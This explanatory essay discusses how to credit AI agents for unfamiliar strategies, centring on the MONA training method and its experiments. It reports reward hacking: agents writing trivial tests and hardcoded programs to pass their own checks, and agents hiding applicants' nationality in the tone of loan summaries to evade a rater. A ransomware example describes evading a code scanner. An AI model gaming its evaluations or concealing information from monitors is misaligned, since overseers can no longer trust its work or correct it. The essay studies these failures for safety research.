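# Rewarding AI agents for unfamiliar strategies while keeping them understandable to overseers

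## Why overseers under-reward strategies they do not recognise

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number, the reward, and a training algorithm makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Someone or something has to decide what earns reward, and this becomes hard when the system acts in ways its judges do not understand. The best-known example of such an action is Move 37, which AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played in the second game of its March 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol.

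AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Demis Hassabis (2026) recalls that professional commentators first thought AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. That figure measures only how unusual the move was, though Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game had the same odds and won him that game. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page quotes Lee as saying he had thought of the program as a machine for calculating probabilities until he saw the move, which he called creative.

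AlphaGo could learn to value such moves without anyone understanding them, because Go has an exact rule for who has won. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a reward based only on that rule, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and zero at every point before the end of the game. Training began with a neural network that learned from 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players, and it got 57% of unseen moves right. A copy of that network then played against earlier versions of itself and learned from the results, after which it beat the original in more than 80% of games. A program trained only to imitate would have ranked a 1-in-10,000 move near the bottom. The full program still used the imitating network to choose which moves to examine first, but it judged how good those moves were with another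 network that predicted the winner, together with fast playouts to the end of the game.

Few tasks outside games come with such a rule. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use Move 37 to show what changes without one. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a sequence of actions, and an overseer is the person, model or combined process that decides how much reward each action gets. If the reward might be wrong, a high-scoring action that baffles the overseer has two possible explanations. The agent may have found something good that people had missed, or it may have entered an unfamiliar situation where the reward no longer tracks what anyone wanted. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that people can reliably tell which has happened, or even notice that they need to.

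An overseer who cannot tell discoveries from exploits will under-reward discoveries even without any prejudice against them. Suppose an agent takes ten high-scoring actions that the overseer cannot follow. One is a discovery worth +1, and nine are harmful exploits worth −1 each. Because the overseer cannot tell them apart, the fair reward for each is the average, −0.8, and training discourages the discovery as strongly as the exploits. If nine were discoveries and one were an exploit, the fair reward would be +0.8, and the exploit would receive it too. Telling the overseer to be more open-minded would raise the reward for exploits along with discoveries, so the overseer instead needs information that distinguishes them.

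### How an action gets its reward

An agent works through an episode, which is one attempt at a task, step by step. Ordinary RL trains each action on all the reward that follows it in the episode. The credit for the action at step $t$ is

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In AlphaGo's case only the final reward differs from zero and it counts in full. Training therefore makes every move of a won game more likely, blunders included, and every move of a lost game less likely. Over a great many games the blunders turn up more often in the losses, and that difference sorts good moves from bad ones.

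Outcome reward is based on what happens after the agent acts. It doesn't require a theory of why an action worked, so AlphaGo could learn moves from it that no professional would have recommended. It also rewards any method that produces the measured result.

When rewards are based on approval, the overseer judges an action before seeing its real consequences and rewards it according to how useful it seems for the future. Farquhar and colleagues allow the overseer to put as much effort into this judgement as it likes, even running prediction markets or entire research projects, as long as the reward does not depend on what the action actually led to. Such an overseer will not reward an elaborate exploit whose point it cannot see, but for the same reason it would not have rewarded AlphaGo's Move 37.

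### Reward hacks, and what legibility is for

Reward hacking means getting high reward through behaviour the designer would not want if they understood it. A single-step reward hack is one undesired action that earns a high reward by itself. For example, users tend to rate agreement highly, so a chatbot reply that endorses a user's mistaken belief can outscore a truthful one. A multi-step reward hack is an undesired plan in which at least two steps are needed together to get the reward. A coding agent that writes its own tests might write correct but trivially easy ones, then write poor code that passes them. Both steps are needed because the poor code would fail proper tests, and the easy tests gain the agent little on their own.

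Ordinary RL teaches the second kind of hack because it credits the writing of the tests with the reward the code later earns. The method in *MONA* removes that link by training each action only on its own immediate reward, including approval. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents the agent from learning excellent strategies that nobody understands, as well as harmful ones.

How much overseers under-reward an unfamiliar strategy depends on its legibility, the degree to which they can follow why it should work. Farquhar and colleagues describe the strategies that human experts can understand as lying within a spotlight, and cite AlphaGo as proof that RL can find strategies outside it. A new strategy can still lie within the spotlight if someone can explain it. Legibility therefore lets an overseer approve an unfamiliar strategy in advance and gives the overseer a chance to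 spot an exploit before it does damage. However, a legible strategy is not necessarily a good one. If explanations raise the reward, training favours persuasive explanations whether or not they are true, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting an agent argue for its action before the overseer approves it can make single-step hacks more likely.

### How well language-model judges recognise unconventional work

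People cannot read every action an agent takes in training, so developers often leave the scoring to a judge, a language model that serves as all or part of the overseer. Researchers have measured whether these judges notice unconventional work, and the judges have mostly done poorly.

In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with 573 unconventional solutions to practical problems that require using everyday objects in unintended ways. They had language models write conventional counterparts, checked these with human annotators, and rephrased both sets in the same style so that the wording would not reveal which solutions were unconventional. Their best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave the unconventional solutions an average of 3.02 out of 5 and the conventional ones 2.60. Scores within each group varied by about a point either way, so the two groups overlapped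 heavily. Asking whether a solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional" produced contradictory verdicts on about 20% of solutions. In a smaller test, the judge rated 20 cases three times each. Its verdicts were consistent on 40% of the cases, and more than half of those consistent verdicts were wrong.

The judge was also biased in one direction, but Lu and colleagues are inconsistent about which. According to their chart's caption, it labelled solutions conventional too often, but according to their main text it did the opposite. Only the first would be a failure to recognise unusual work. Given this contradiction, the judge's instability is the safer finding.

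Judges newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet have the same trouble with wording. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on research ideas. They used papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference whose reviewers had agreed on whether the work was original. They paired the original papers either with unoriginal ones or with ideas that a language model had generated from only a topic, and asked the judge which idea was the novel one. One version of the prompt mentioned that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. On pairs with a machine-written idea, deleting that sentence changed GPT-5.4's verdict in 55.8% of cases and lowered its accuracy by 52.6 points. The accuracy figure assumes that the machine-written ideas are less novel, but even if that assumption is wrong, one of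 the two verdicts must be mistaken whenever GPT-5.4 changed its answer.

Giving the judges related papers helped only some of them, and sometimes it hurt. Without the papers, one judge agreed with the reviewers that an idea joining two concepts was novel. After reading earlier papers on each concept, it reversed its verdict and called the proposal "a direct combination of existing ingredients". An overseer that works this way would mark down any new strategy whose parts are familiar.

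A different weakness appears when judges must put a number on novelty, as a reward would require. In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) asked six models to rate research ideas from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with those of human experts. The ratings bunched at 3 and 4, and five of the six models never gave a 1 or a 5 to an idea that deserved it. Yet the models' written reasons covered about 60 to 80% of the points the experts had raised. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of open models at the end of their reasoning. It predicted the experts' scores, including the top ones, better than any prompting method they tried, so some of the failure seems to lie in turning a judgement into a number. Accuracy stayed low even with the classifier. Without it, a reward based on the models' ratings would reward an outstanding idea about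 as much as a decent one.

The most encouraging results come from *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026), which followed agents through repeated attempts at ten Kaggle machine-learning competitions. Three human annotators rated 300 attempts from 0 (routine, such as adjusting a learning rate) to 4 (transformational), according to how far each departed from earlier attempts in the same run. LLM judges used the same scale, and stronger judges came closer to the human ratings. The rank correlation with those ratings was 0.544 for GPT-OSS-120B, around 0.7 for three larger open models, and 0.732 for GPT-5. Removing parts of GPT-5's instructions never lowered its correlation below 0.684, a much smaller change than the swings Sternlicht and colleagues saw.

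The most likely reason for the contrast is that the judge's question was easier. The judge could see every earlier attempt and only had to compare, whereas the novelty of a research idea depends on a whole literature. The result is encouraging for an overseer who wants to know whether an agent has changed its approach, but it is less informative about whether the new approach deserves reward.

### Recognising a strategy and rewarding it

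The commentators in Seoul easily saw that Move 37 was unusual, but they misjudged its value. The studies of judges test only whether judges can recognise an unusual strategy, and none of them trained an agent on the judges' verdicts. They therefore don't show how much reward a good unconventional strategy would receive in practice.

In Bhushan and colleagues' data, novelty had little relation to performance. For the agent running on GPT-5, changes in how far its attempts departed from earlier ones had almost no correlation with changes in its competition score (−0.021). Its solutions scored 1.42 for novelty against the record of human solutions, on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.74 for those of human gold medallists, yet only 21.25% of its runs reached medal level. As a control, Bhushan and colleagues took solutions that agents had written for one competition and scored their novelty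 as if they were entries in a quite different one. These averaged 2.39. A novelty bonus with no check on usefulness would therefore give the highest rewards to answers to the wrong problem. This matters because Bhushan and colleagues suggest their measure of novelty within a run as a possible training signal.

The grading of mathematical proofs, which measures correctness rather than novelty, provides evidence closer to the question of reward. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares model graders given a reference solution or marking scheme with a grader given neither. The grader given neither awarded weak proofs (worth 0 to 2 points) an average of 1.7 points too many, and strong proofs (worth 5 to 7) about 0.8 points fewer than the informed grader did. Of the 20 largest disagreements, 80% involved proofs with a sophisticated presentation but a fundamental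 logical error. Overseers also lack a reference solution when they judge a new strategy.

### Three questions for each proposal

Each proposal for crediting unfamiliar strategies gives the overseer a substitute for that missing reference, such as a simulated trial, a checking tool, an opposing model, a stronger judge or a test of the finished result. The proposals differ in which strategies they can credit and which problems they reintroduce, and the same three questions apply to all of them.

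1. Which unfamiliar strategies can it credit? A win at Go credits strategies that nobody can explain; an overseer who reads arguments can credit only those that someone can. Most of the experiments measured correctness or hacking and not novelty, so the answer is often an inference from how the method works.
2. What information about outcomes reaches the reward? It may be none at all, a prediction, the result of a simulation, or what really happened.
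3. Which kind of reward hacking becomes possible again? A reward that responds to real results can once more pay for early steps that rig a later measurement, and a judge that responds to explanations can pay for a single convincing falsehood. Go escapes both problems, because no move can alter the rule that decides who has won.

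## Rewarding only what the overseer can foresee: the test-writing experiment

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, never rewards an agent's action for results that come later, so the agent has nothing to gain from rigging a later measurement. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the agent will also miss some excellent strategies. How many it misses depends on what the overseer can foresee.

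### Two sources of foresight

An agent's policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which it picks actions. At step $i$ the agent is in a state $s_i$, meaning the situation it faces, and the policy picks the action $\pi(s_i)$. Ordinary RL looks for a policy that satisfies

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s_i, a) + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T \,\big]$$

The bracket contains the usual discounted credit for an action, from the reward for taking it now, $r(s_i, a)$, to the reward at the last step, $T$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average of this credit over the ways the episode could go from here, and $\arg\max_a$ is the action $a$ with the largest average.

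MONA drops all the later rewards and puts a single term in their place:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \right)$$

The instantaneous reward, $r^I$, is the task's own reward for the current step. The approval, $r^A$, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task.

In a post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues describe the later rewards and the approval as two different sources of foresight. An agent trained with the later rewards learns by trial and error which early actions lead to high rewards later, whether or not anyone can explain why, while an agent trained with the approval learns to prepare for the future only in ways that an overseer expected to help.

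The training procedure changes only slightly. The agent still plays through whole episodes, but before each update the developers split the episodes into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward if it isn't already included, and run a standard RL algorithm on the steps.

The instantaneous reward can still depend on an action's immediate outcome, such as whether a program passes its tests, but later steps cannot affect the reward for earlier ones.

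### Why preparing later rewards gains the agent nothing

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about this using a causal influence diagram, a drawing in which arrows run from each quantity to the quantities it affects. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that quantity, to a reward used to train it.

In ordinary RL, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on to the end of the episode. Each of these states affects a reward, and training credits the action with all of those rewards. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every later state and reward, including any measurement that determines the reward.

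Under MONA, the action still affects all those later states, but only the instantaneous reward and the approval for the current step count towards it, and neither depends on the later states. Even if the agent knew how to set up a hack three steps ahead, training would give it no credit for doing so.

The theorem leaves one incentive in place, to influence the approval itself, for example by convincing a human rater that an action will turn out well. The theorem is also only about incentives, so it does not guarantee behaviour. An agent might still carry out a multi-step hack if the preparatory step happened to look good to the overseer for other reasons, or if the agent had picked up a goal elsewhere in training that the hack would serve.

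### The test-writing experiment

Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on short Python problems to see whether removing the incentive changes what an agent learns. In each episode, the agent first wrote ten tests for the problem, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should return. It then wrote a program, with both the problem and its tests in view. The researchers used 649 problems for training and held out 500 for evaluation.

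A copy of the same model, with its weights fixed throughout training, graded the tests. A test earned 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output was correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 if neither was. The average score was the main part of the reward for writing tests. The grading did not account for coverage, meaning how much of the problem the tests examined, so ten copies of one easy test could earn full marks. The program's reward was the fraction of the agent's own tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character of code.

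Farquhar and colleagues designed the gap in the grading to represent a future in which people can check only part of an agent's work and must rely on the agent to help measure the rest. They treat the grade for the tests as the approval, because the tests contribute to the final goal only by helping to produce the program.

A made-up case shows how ordinary RL and MONA reward thorough and trivial tests. The experiment gave the tests' grade a tenth of the weight of the program's score. Suppose that every test the agent writes is valid and correct, and that its program would pass six out of ten thorough tests or all ten trivial ones. If we ignore the length penalty and the small formatting adjustments, ordinary RL rewards writing thorough tests with 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and writing trivial tests with 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1. Under MONA both earn 0.1, so trivial tests lose their advantage even though the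 overseer never notices that they are trivial.

Both methods used the same rewards. They differed only in whether training credited the program's score to the tests, so any difference in the results comes from that and not from better supervision. Because the agent got a grade for each step under both methods, the experiment also tests the common alternative of grading each step while training with ordinary RL.

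### What the agents learned

Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. The agents trained with ordinary RL reached a higher measured reward than the MONA agents, but their programs did badly on held-out tests, which did not count towards the reward. The MONA agents' programs did better on those tests. MONA's lower measured reward follows almost by definition, since ordinary RL maximises the total reward and MONA does not.

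The difference emerges gradually in the transcripts. At the start, the agent's programs contained obvious mistakes, such as returning the larger of two numbers when the problem asked for the smaller. After 300 to 400 training steps, the programs had improved under both methods, but the tests had begun to differ. On a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of each word, the ordinary RL agent tested only single words and the empty string. The MONA agent also tested phrases, single letters and a lone space, though both sets of tests contained errors.

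After about 500 training steps, the ordinary RL agent was hacking openly. In one case, when asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program called Python's sorting function. That correct program would also have passed the ten identical tests and was only eight characters longer, so the wrong program earned just 0.016 more reward on this problem. Later in training, the ordinary RL agent settled on repeating one test and writing a program that returned a constant.

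Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the length penalty made this behaviour particularly strong. They call the penalty small, but it took between 0.2 and 1.0 off a typical program's score, and 1.0 is the most a program could gain by passing its tests. How badly ordinary RL did may therefore depend heavily on this design choice.

The MONA agent wrote broader tests even though the grader ignored coverage under both methods and a simple test is, if anything, easier to get right. Most likely, MONA left the model's existing test-writing habits largely alone, while ordinary RL trained them away. The experiment is good evidence that MONA can remove a reason to cheat, but it doesn't show that MONA can reward an unusual approach, because it measured whether programs were correct and whether agents hacked, not whether their approaches were novel.

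The setting was also somewhat artificial. Gemini could already solve problems like these, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it to act as a "bad programmer" and write an incorrect solution. Without that instruction, ordinary RL agents still learned to hack, but the MONA agents learned nothing new. In their post, Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they worked hard to make hacking easy to observe. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often such hacks would arise in ordinary development. An independent follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), covers another of the paper's experiments, a small grid game, and does not replicate the test-writing experiment.

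### The hack that fits inside one step

The agent could still cheat while writing the program. Some agents wrote a long chain of if-else statements that checked which test input the program had received and returned the expected answer, without solving the problem. MONA gives this trick as much credit as ordinary RL does, because it is a single action with an immediate reward. The length penalty removed the advantage of cheating this way, because a long chain uses many characters.

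Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward when they notice a hack, which works only on the hacks they notice. Farquhar and colleagues argue that hacks are easier to notice and fix within a single step. One action gives an agent fewer ways to undermine its evaluation and less chance to reach a situation no person has seen before. Developers also choose the size of a step, so they can limit the damage one action could do.

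MONA's protection depends on how much the agent does in each step. If the agent had submitted its tests and its program together as one action, writing trivial tests would have been a single-step hack, which MONA does not prevent. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. They expect this to be a strong constraint for agents with strongly superhuman abilities, and they do not know how small the steps would have to be.

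### How much novelty the overseer can credit

Under MONA, an agent can earn instantaneous reward for unfamiliar work if the benefit appears within the same step. For example, a program that passes its tests by a method nobody recognises scores as well as a textbook solution of the same length. If the benefit comes later, the agent earns reward for it only if the overseer foresees it.

How much the overseer must see depends on how it forms its approval. Farquhar and colleagues analyse a case in which the overseer asks how much reward it would earn if it took over after the agent's action. Let $\mu$ be the overseer's own policy, and let $V_\mu(s)$ be the total reward that the overseer would earn on average by continuing from state $s$. The approval is then the average of $V_\mu$ over the states the action might lead to, and the full MONA reward for an action is

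$$Q_\mu(s_i, a) = r^I(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V_\mu(s_{i+1})\right]$$

This is the value of letting the agent act once and then handing the task to the overseer. The agent can always choose the action the overseer would have taken, so its best action is worth at least as much. The same is true in every later state. An agent that always takes the best action therefore earns at least as much in total as the overseer would alone. This argument, known as the policy improvement theorem, shows that MONA has an advantage over imitation, which at best matches the overseer.

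Suppose no reward arrives in the current step. The overseer's usual action leads to a state from which the overseer would earn 5, while an unusual action leads to a state from which it could earn 8. The unusual action gets an approval of 8 and the usual one gets 5, so training favours the unusual action even if the overseer would never have thought of it. Similarly, a chess teacher might never find a particular sacrifice, yet see that she could win from the position it leads to.

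An unusual action might lead to a state from which the overseer would earn only 3, although a better player would earn 10. Its approval is then 3 instead of the usual 5, so training discourages it.

The overseer refuses this action even if the agent is the better player. The 10 might depend on one more unusual move, after which even the overseer could collect the reward. If the agent reached this state by accident, it would learn to make that move, because the move's approval would be 10, compared with 3 for what the overseer would do. But it would not learn to reach the state on purpose, because the action that led there gets no credit for the 10.

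In the test-writing experiment's hack, writing trivial tests helps the agent only when combined with a poor program that passes them, just as the refused action helps only when combined with the move that follows it. MONA does not distinguish between the good combination and the bad one, and blocks both for the same reason.

If the overseer learned about the follow-up move, perhaps because the agent explained it, the overseer would expect to earn 10 from that state and would approve the action it had refused. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA produces an optimal agent if the approval reflects each state's value under the best possible play. The overseer's foresight therefore limits which long-term strategies the agent can learn, and training on one step at a time does not by itself rule out brilliant ones.

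Both theorems are about the reward that the task measures, so they don't help if that reward is for the wrong thing. They also assume that the approval is exactly right. If the overseer expects to earn 9 from a state where it would really earn 1, the agent will choose that state over the one worth 8 and do worse than the overseer's usual 5.

### Byrnes's case that the cost is very high

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects errors like this to be normal in difficult projects. He makes this argument in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, which he first wrote about an earlier, less formal version of the proposal. Farquhar and colleagues later confirmed to him that MONA was the same idea.

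Byrnes asks readers to imagine doing a project while caring only about how the next step would look to a boss who inspects it before it takes effect. This is stranger than working for an employer whose goals one doesn't share. Even a lazy employee cares a little about whether an email gets a reply, because the reply will affect next week's work, but the reply matters to an agent trained with MONA only to the extent that the overseer anticipated it.

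Byrnes thinks one consequence is that the agent will fail at steps that depend on detailed knowledge of the project. His example is an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. This may be an excellent question, but an overseer who has not followed the design closely can't tell. Agreeing that the question is reasonable isn't enough, because the agent is looking for whatever proposal scores highest. The overseer would have to pick out this question from thousands or even a million similar ones that achieve nothing. Byrnes thinks the project would go much worse than if the overseer did the work alone, unless inspecting a step meant nearly redoing the project up to that point.

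This is compatible with the policy improvement theorem, which guarantees that the agent will do at least as well as an overseer who knows what every resulting state is worth. Byrnes is describing an overseer who doesn't know this, because the relevant knowledge built up in the agent during earlier steps. His disagreement with Farquhar and colleagues is therefore mostly about how accurate an overseer's approval can be with reasonable effort.

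He sees a particular problem with actions meant to gather information. Suppose an AI reports that it is unsure how to calculate the legal limit for certain laser pulses and proposes buying the official safety standard for $225. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether the AI already knows the answer, and the overseer cannot look inside it to check. The AI has no particular reason to be honest, since training rewards whichever proposal looks best. An overseer can approve purchases that seem likely to resolve the AI's confusion, but those may not be the ones that do. This would be a serious handicap for an agent that is supposed to discover new strategies, because research consists largely of finding out what one doesn't know.

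Byrnes's last example is Move 37. If an agent can earn credit only for reasons its overseer understands, it cannot act on an understanding of the world that the overseer lacks. He accepts that long, AI-assisted inspections would reduce this problem but doubts they would eliminate it.

The argument rests on thought experiments. Byrnes says he thinks, rather than knows, that each of the three points is true, and he worries that he did not try hard enough to find good counterarguments. His prediction is about AI capable of transforming the world. He thought that MONA might not reduce the capabilities of the systems that existed when he wrote, and might even improve them. He still held his view of future AI in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), where he rejects MONA mainly because he expects it to limit an agent's capabilities.

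### How Farquhar and colleagues answer

Farquhar and colleagues agree with Byrnes about Move 37, which they say would be difficult if not impossible to achieve with MONA. They deliberately accept this loss to keep out harmful strategies, and they think the trade is probably worthwhile once AI systems are far more capable than people. The trade is less attractive if the lost strategies include ordinary competent work like the question about bolts, so Byrnes's other two examples are stronger objections to MONA.

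Their reply to the wider worry is that evaluating a plan is easier than producing it. They consider it too conservative to approve only what the overseer could complete alone, as in the example with 5 and 8. In most cases they would have the overseer predict how useful an action will be if the agent carries on with the task. An overseer who knew that the agent was a strong player could then approve the move that leads to 10, provided that it could see roughly why the agent would succeed from there. (This is one of six ways of constructing approval that they discuss, and some of the others let simulated or real outcomes back in.)

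How far this helps depends on the kind of evaluation. Confirming that a proposal makes sense is often much easier than thinking of it, but Byrnes's overseer has the harder job of ranking one useful proposal above a great many plausible imitations. Evidence from judges of research ideas is discouraging. Sternlicht and colleagues found that deleting one sentence from the instructions reversed many of GPT-5.4's verdicts on which idea was new.

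A reader of the post similarly asked whether agents that use computers would learn to impress their judges without getting anything done. Farquhar and colleagues replied with the example of booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu when the agent should have gone to the booking page. But the overseer can see the episode's history, so it should then approve going back and would be unlikely to immediately repeat the mistake. They expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but still able to complete tasks. They also suggested letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action before scoring it, which seemed safe to them and would prevent many simple errors.

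Both suggestions would help with the bolt supplier. The overseer could learn from the history why the design needed the answer, and from the immediate result whether the supplier gave one. But a history long enough to explain the question might take nearly as long to study as the design took to produce, which is the problem Byrnes predicted. And an overseer who saw the safety standard after the AI bought it still couldn't tell whether the AI already knew its contents.

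Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought serious reward hacking was still rare and multi-step hacking rarer, so developers would do better to improve their monitoring and fix hacks as they appeared. They expect that approach to fail as agents become more capable. In their example, an agent given the task of making money discovers that it can send ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If developers then use ordinary RL to train the agent against the scanner, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent would get no reward for compressing the code unless the overseer saw some benefit in it. The researchers would consider MONA earlier if even a low rate of disguised failures were unacceptable and developers didn't trust their monitor to catch them all.

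They also argue that a MONA agent can surpass its overseer. It may work faster and at a larger scale than people can, which could make new strategies possible, and it may think of strategies that it can then explain. Another reader proposed testing this directly by letting the overseer model choose the actions itself and checking whether the MONA agent did better. The agent might copy the overseer, produce impressive but useless actions, or find useful ones the overseer would have missed.

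Farquhar and colleagues had not run that comparison, but they noted that scores on the held-out tests rose during MONA training. If the overseer is the same model as the untrained agent, a rising score means that the agent has become better than the overseer. They conceded that this argument does not fully hold for the test-writing experiment, because they had told the agent, but not the grader, to program badly, so the grader was stronger than the agent at the start. Part of the reward also came from running the program, which gave the agent information that no judge had to foresee.

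## Trying an action out with a frozen model: the loan application experiment

An overseer who can't tell whether a puzzling action is a discovery or an exploit could try it out before rewarding it. The overseer would copy the agent's situation into a sandbox (a simulated environment cut off from the real one), take the action there, let someone continue the task, and base the reward on the result. AlphaGo similarly judged positions partly by playing them out quickly to the end of the game. With a trial like this, the overseer doesn't have to understand why an action works. But the trial also makes the reward depend on an outcome, and MONA's protection against multi-step hacks relies on approval that doesn't depend on outcomes. The remaining protection depends on who continues the task and where.

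### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, ranging from predictions that involve no outcomes to a calculation based only on outcomes. The earlier example helps to compare them. In it, an unusual action leads to a state from which the overseer would earn 3 instead of the usual 5, but the agent would earn 10.

1. The overseer predicts how well it would finish the task itself. The unusual action gets 3. Unfamiliar actions earn credit only if the overseer can see how it would follow them up. The remaining hack is an action that makes the overseer too optimistic about what it could do next.
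2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does. The unusual action can now get 10, provided that the overseer sees why it would help. An action that only looks useful can still earn approval.
3. The overseer asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market. Any strategy that the predictor understands can earn credit. However, the predictor may correctly forecast that a hack will score well without mentioning that it is a hack.
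4. The overseer finishes the task in a realistic simulator, and its score there becomes the approval. The unusual action gets 3 if the overseer does as badly as expected, but more if it does better than anyone foresaw, so an action can earn credit even if nobody knows why it helps. The agent gains nothing from hacks that the overseer would almost never complete. It does gain from nudging the overseer into completing one unwittingly.
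5. The agent finishes the task in the simulator. The unusual action gets 10, and Move 37 would get full credit in a simulated game. So would almost any hack that ordinary RL teaches, except those that exploit some feature of the real world that the simulator lacks. Farquhar and colleagues remark that one might as well use ordinary RL inside the simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task for real, and the overseer calculates the approval from the rewards that follow. This is ordinary RL under another name, with all its discoveries and all its hacks.

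The order is based on argument rather than measurement. Farquhar and colleagues expect approval that depends more on outcomes to generally bring higher measured reward and less safety, and they leave finding the best balance to others.

Nathan Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* is an early attempt to do so, in a grid game where the agent is meant to push one box into a hole but can hack the game by blocking a camera and pushing in two. Heath trained one simple classifier to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to the hack. The difference between their predictions served as the approval. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% when the approval was exact. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, while the original experiment used about a million,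 and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. A classifier that predicts hacks needs examples that someone has labelled as hacks, so it is a poor model of an overseer who can't recognise them.

Heath left approval from simulations to future work. Farquhar and colleagues had already tried one version of it, using loan applications.

### An experiment in which the unfair answer always scores best

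The researchers generated applications for a $5,000 loan, each giving the applicant's age, gender, income, expenses, occupation and education. They set the right answer to "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed a random 30% of these answers. Finally, they made every applicant whose answer was now "accept" Welsh and the rest English. Nationality therefore always predicts the right answer, while comparing income with expenses predicts it 70% of the time.

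The agent, again Gemini 1.5 Flash, first rewrites the application as a summary of the relevant factors, which should leave out nationality. It then accepts or rejects the application based only on that summary. The agent gains 1 point for a correct decision and loses 1 for a wrong one. A frozen model, meaning one whose weights don't change during training, rates how much the summary mentions or hints at nationality, and the agent loses up to 1 point depending on the rating.

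An agent that decides by cash flow alone can expect

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

points per decision, while an agent that knows the nationality can earn the full 1. Farquhar and colleagues want the lower score, because the decisions behind it are fairer. To get the higher one, the agent must smuggle the nationality past the rater in the first step and use it in the second.

As in the test-writing experiment, ordinary RL and MONA used the same rewards, but only ordinary RL gave the first step credit for the second step's reward. Under MONA, the rating was the summary's only reward and served as its approval. This approval was very narrow because a summary could omit the applicant's income and still get full marks. The MONA agent relied on the model's existing ability to write a usable summary, and it could mainly learn how to decide.

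Over five runs of each method, the rater deducted less than 0.002 points from either kind of agent. The MONA agents' decisions scored about 0.4, the most they could score fairly. The agents trained with ordinary RL scored higher, so they must have been using nationality even though the rater found no sign of it in their summaries.

### How changing the nationality reveals the hack

Farquhar and colleagues confirmed this by changing the nationality in each application and keeping everything else the same, including which answer counted as correct. The change should not affect the decisions or score of an agent that ignores nationality, but an agent that relies only on nationality should reverse every decision, and its score should fall from 1 to −1. The ordinary RL agents' score fell sharply, while the MONA agents' score barely changed.

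This is stronger evidence than a suspicious-looking summary would be. The two versions of an application differ in only one detail, so any difference in the decisions must come from that detail. Because the agent decides without seeing the application, it must have got the information from the summary. The test works even if nobody can find or decode the signal.

In this case the signal was the summary's tone. An applicant of one nationality tended to get a more favourable description than an applicant of the other nationality with the same finances. Each summary looked reasonable by itself, and the pattern appeared only when the researchers compared summaries that should have been the same.

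The rater did not cause this concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its score, so the agent gained points for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary RL agent still hid it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, and that learning to hint at it was easier than learning to state it. An overseer therefore can't assume that agents will be open about a strategy just because nobody penalises them for mentioning it.

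### Replacing the rater with a trial

In a third version of the experiment, Farquhar and colleagues still trained the model one step at a time, as MONA requires, but changed how they calculated approval. A frozen model read each summary and decided whether to grant the loan, and the reward for that decision was used as the summary's approval. Such a simulated continuation is called a rollout. The new approval was much less narrow, because a summary that left out the applicant's income would lead to worse decisions and earn less.

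The hack came back quickly. When the researchers changed the applicants' nationality, the results changed too, so nationality was again influencing the decisions. The agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model responded to that tone without being trained to.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows why the agent learned this. Suppose the frozen model follows cash flow when it reads a neutral summary, so that neutral summaries score 0.4 on average, but follows a clear slant 80% of the time when a summary has one. If the agent slants each summary in favour of Welsh applicants and against English ones, the frozen model will be right 80% of the time, and the summaries will score 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Training therefore favours the slant. The original rater deducts nothing for either kind of summary, so training with it favours neither.

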